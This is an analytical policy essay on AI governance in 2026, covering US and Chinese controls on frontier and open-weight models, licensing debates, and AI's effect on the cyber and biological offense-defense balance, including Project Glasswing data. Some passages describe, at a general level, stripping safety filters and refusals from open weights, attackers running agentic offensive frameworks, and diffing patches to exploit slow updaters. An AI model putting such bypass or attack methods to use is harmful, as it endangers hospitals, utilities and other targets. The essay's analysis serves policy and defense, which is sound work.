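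The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* concludes from the shutdown that the government had found a "kill switch" for the technology. According to *White House will ad hoc decide who can individually access*, officials cleared about 100 American companies to use Mythos before they lifted the order. To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models too. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" with standards devised in secret. By October the administration had a framework but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers.

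This is the best evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about state power. A voluntary program and something close to a license system were introduced within months of each other, although the June 12 order used a different legal power and did not develop from the voluntary program. The evidence is more about government discretion than licensing itself. A statute with published standards and a right of appeal might work quite differently.

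China is also extending state control over what its companies may publish. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to let companies release basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and restrict the most sensitive ones to domestic use. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Vivek Chilukuri describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

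The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access through APIs. A foreign company that could no longer download a Chinese model could still use it through an API, where the developer could monitor its use and cut off access. This would shift control from users to the developer, as Kapoor and Narayanan predict, but an attacker could still open an account.

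### Bomb instructions and encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan support their warning with two precedents. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. In the second case, the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read all private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

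Encryption is the closer parallel, because officials were trying to control software that anyone could copy. But the comparison favors the case against restrictions, because encryption mainly protects its users, and officials feared that it would hide criminals. An AI model that finds software flaws can help someone attack a hospital as well as defend one. Lawmakers could follow the bomb bill and punish people who knowingly help an attacker instead of banning publication, but a model may do much of the work that a bomb manual leaves to the reader.

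Both precedents also weaken the fear that state power would expand permanently, since legislators or courts limited the government each time. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a counterexample, the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Courts might not protect AI models as they did encryption. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any license system should include free-speech protections regardless.

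### Can a license be both unenforceable and stifling?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubted that both halves of the 2023 argument could be true, since licensing either stifles competition or doesn't. Mowshowitz allowed one exception, a rule that holds back other developers but not enough to prevent the danger.

A rule that only lawful companies obey fits this exception, because it can reduce competition without containing the capability. Suppose 20 companies could build a dangerous model. A license requirement discourages 15 of them, three get licenses, and two ignore the rule and sell to anyone. Lawful customers now have three suppliers instead of 20, while criminals can still buy from two.

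This answer works less well for open weights. An attacker can use a model that a lawful company has published, so a rule that binds only lawful companies could still cut off much of the supply. If the United States and China both enforced it, they might delay attackers considerably. Kapoor and Narayanan could then no longer say that the rule does nothing, and would have to argue that its harms outweigh the benefit of the delay. Mowshowitz also complained that their points about concentration and security do not address the risk of extinction, but Kapoor and Narayanan already concede that nonproliferation looks appealing if AI becomes a superintelligence.

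A mistaken release is also much harder to correct than a mistaken restriction, because nobody can recall published weights. Kahn adds that users can remove the filters that screen requests to an open model, and that someone with the weights can always find a way past its trained refusals. Developers therefore have good reason to test a model before publishing its weights, though withholding them gains little if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model.

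### Which restrictions would cause these harms?

The predicted harms depend heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Company power | Fragility | State power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Little change, unless officials favor some companies | May reveal flaws early | Small, but can become informal approval |
| License for each frontier model | Favors companies that can afford to comply | Fewer models to choose from | Large, especially if standards are secret |
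| Order against a named model | Sends customers to rivals | Cuts off every user at once | Very large while it lasts |
| Ban on open weights | Removes the main alternative to closed models | Fewer models and less outside research | Extends to publication itself |

A US rule, since rescinded, shows how a government can avoid most of the harm to competition. It controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox* quotes the agency's reason, that the benefits of open-weight models "currently outweigh the risks". But because of this exemption, the rule could not contain a capability once a developer had published a model that had it. A ban on open weights would be more effective for a time, but it is also the measure most likely to cause the harms that Kapoor and Narayanan predict.

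A ban limited to models with dangerous biological skills would do less damage if testers can identify those models reliably. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgments may be wrong. An overly strict test would turn the limited ban into a general ban on frontier open models, while a lax one would let a dangerous model spread worldwide.

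## Does slow diffusion protect states from non-state attackers?

Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that slow diffusion protects states from non-state attackers. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology. Their forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy is therefore little help in predicting misuse. They base their argument about misuse on the offense-defense balance and on how well society prepares.

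Kapoor and Narayanan have no general theory of how AI will divide power between states and non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorists, who act without a government's authority. Their views on diffusion and misuse have implications for that division, but they do not state these implications themselves. Non-state actors can also do harm without gaining power over a state. A gang that extorts money from a hospital, for example, gains such power only if it can force the government to act or keep it from governing.

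### The adoption gap

A small group can download a hacking tool, use it the same day, and try again if it fails. A hospital that wants to defend its network with AI has to find the money, test the system, train its staff, and follow the rules on patient data. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous. This implies that some of the places that most need new defenses, such as hospitals and power grids, will be among the last to get them.

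Hospitals have good reasons to be careful with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

In September 2026, David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a further difficulty for security work. Martin (2026) reports his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*: an attack gives a clear signal of success, which suits automated tools, while defense often gives none. A failed attack does the attacker little harm. A bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. The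 gap between attackers and defenders would therefore remain even if hospitals had more money and less paperwork.

AI also makes the slowest defenders easier to find. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same flawed software, and 950 of them install the fix within a month. An attacker who searches by hand may never find the other 50. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, can check all 1,000 with little effort. Good average security therefore protects a country less than it used to.

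Slow diffusion probably helps defenders in one way. A utility that has not connected AI to its machinery has not given attackers a new system to break into, though its existing systems still have all their flaws.

### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to cope

Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence comes from downstream defenses, which work where an attack reaches its target. The email filters and browser protections they recommend against phishing, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests hinders casual attackers, but they consider it too easy to get around to be the main defense.

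Some downstream defenses spread quickly. A browser maker can update millions of computers at once, and a school gets the protection without deciding anything. Fixes for industrial equipment can spread more slowly, because each plant may have to schedule its own shutdown before installing them. The adoption gap is therefore likely to be much narrower for email and browsers than for power grids.

Defenders also have deeper access to their own systems. They can often examine source code outsiders cannot see, and they can test a program before releasing it. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why earlier bug-finding tools favored defense. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead the program into each part of its code. Both have long found flaws at a scale no person could match,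 and anyone can download them free. Yet they became core tools of defense, funded mostly by defenders. Google has since added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software.

The fuzzing precedent is encouraging for software companies but less so for their customers. A hospital, for example, usually cannot inspect the code of the equipment it buys. An AI agent can also do much of the work of turning a flaw into an attack, which a fuzzer leaves to its user.

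Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transitions were painful. When malicious software first spread across the internet, it completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Individuals suddenly gained the power to disrupt, but they did not gain a lasting hold over any government, and defenses improved.

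Scholars have debated for decades whether cyber conflict favors attackers, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that they appear to lean toward the view that it does. The report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI's net effect on this balance is not predetermined, because it varies from tool to tool and policy can shape it. Kapoor and Narayanan hold a similar view, and want policymakers to track the balance in each field and shift it by investing in defense. In 2025 they thought automated bug-finding tended to favor defenders, and their objection to restricting it depended on that being true.

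### Biological attacks

In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument relies on physical obstacles. An attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can guard these stages of an attack without controlling AI. To find out where the safeguards fail, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with a model's help. They regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. That comparison holds only if a model gives an attacker little more help than a search engine does.

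Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The result supports the view that hands-on skill is a serious obstacle for a lone attacker without training. It is much weaker evidence about a terrorist group that recruits a trained biologist. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

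### What diffusion means for the power of states

Kapoor and Narayanan also draw on Jeffrey Ding's work, which links a country's power to how well it spreads new technology. On this view, a country gains little from inventing a technology until its firms and public bodies learn to use it, and a rival that spreads the technology better can overtake the inventor. If AI diffuses slowly, no state can quickly turn a lead in research into a much stronger economy.

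Ding's claim is about countries, so extending it to non-state attackers requires further argument. A terrorist group has no national economy to transform and does not need one to carry out an attack. But diffusion does affect how vulnerable its targets are. A state with the world's best AI laboratories is still exposed if its water companies run old, unmaintained software.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues dispute the premise that diffusion will be slow. They argue that Kapoor and Narayanan looked only at the most conservative users of AI, when the most aggressive ones would set the pace. In their view, the most important actors are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. They cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department's $800 million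 in contracts with four AI companies. They also cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it.

The figure for doctors shows that individuals can adopt AI quickly inside a slow institution, but not that the institution has become safer. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan does nothing to protect the hospital's network. The point about governments is stronger, since an intelligence agency can use AI against a terrorist group long before the rest of the economy has adapted. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay does not address this possibility because it explicitly leaves military AI aside.

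Both sides can be partly right, because a state can spy and strike through the agencies that adopt AI first while the hospitals and utilities that are slowest to adopt it leave the country exposed to attack. If so, AI could help non-state groups disrupt a country without helping them defeat its government. They would still gain power if they could disrupt essential services often enough to extract political concessions.

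### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes reports from organizations in several sectors. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which are software that directs AI agents through an attack. Developers originally built these frameworks to test an organization's own defenses. The attackers ran them on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

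The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The agents are "noisy", so defenders can detect them easily, although future versions may be stealthier. These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that existing defenses still work. They also confirm the adoption gap, because the victims are organizations that have not put those defenses in place.

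The findings show more about crime and espionage than about non-state power. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, so small tools can reach important targets. But the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. If states and criminals share a tool, its spread alone doesn't show which of them is gaining on the other.

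### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Counts of software flaws are a rough measure of the race between attackers and defenders. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published flaws in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports separate counts by Cisco's security researchers, and *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports counts by Google's.

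| Count | Flaws published | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, in Cornelißen | More than double the 2025 total by mid-November | Steady at about 1.4% of the total |
| Cisco Talos, in Hinton | Up 105% in a year | Additions to a US government list up 37% |
| Google, in Greig | From 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Because the total number of flaws doubled, the steady 1.4% share implies that the number exploited also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026 so far. The other two counts show smaller increases. On all three, attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but exploitation has grown no faster than discovery.

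Faster fixing can also hurt defenders who are slow to update. When a company releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI for this. Quick fixes by large technology companies can therefore leave a school with an old server worse off.

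None of these counts separates criminals from government spies. They show that opportunities for attack are growing, which may benefit a small group, but they are not evidence that non-state actors have gained power relative to states.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It let about 50 initial partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of those flaws. The project tests whether defenders can use the adaptation buffer, the months before attackers get an equally capable model.

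Judging by the ledger, finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the totals as of November 2: 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

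VulnCheck's comparison makes the project look worse than it is. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*. Newer figures are also better. By November 30, Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic says the 18,000 issues it fixed were in its own systems. The two kinds of issue are not strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the adoption gap, since a rich company with its own AI can fix its problems far faster than open-source maintainers can.

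Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this to mean that the others are of little use to an attacker, but defenders may have reached them first. Either way, defenders' head start is shrinking. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in those eight weeks, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws. An attacker with a good model could find them too. Anthropic will therefore give developers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting with those it reports in January 2027. It accepts that some flaws in critical infrastructure will take longer to fix, and those are likely to be the most valuable to a non-state group that wants leverage over a government.

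In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible, though not certain, that attackers will gain the advantage over defenders.

### Are governments paying for resilience?

Governments have begun to respond, but mostly with plans. Britain is developing Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon, whose agency is building it, warns that nobody has yet made autonomous defense safe enough to rely on. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and called for urgent investment in resilience.

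By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete action from the US federal government, even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. Their example of progress was a letter in which members of Congress urged the government to coordinate better on cyber risks. AI companies have taken some steps themselves. In October, Anthropic recruited 11 firms for a program that brings its models to the defenders of industrial systems (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Kapoor and Narayanan consider Project Glasswing and a similar grant program at OpenAI important but insufficient.

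Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of public funding on how the US government works. In their view, decades of added procedures and veto points have made it hard for legislators and agencies to do their part, so restricting AI companies looks like a way around the problem. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

This explanation fits the United States better than Britain, where a majority government faces fewer veto points but the same neglect has occurred. Cost is probably a large part of the reason in both countries. A hospital that puts off replacing an old system saves money every year until someone attacks it, and then its patients bear much of the harm. Faster lawmaking would help only if legislators used it to fund replacements or require hospitals to pay for them.
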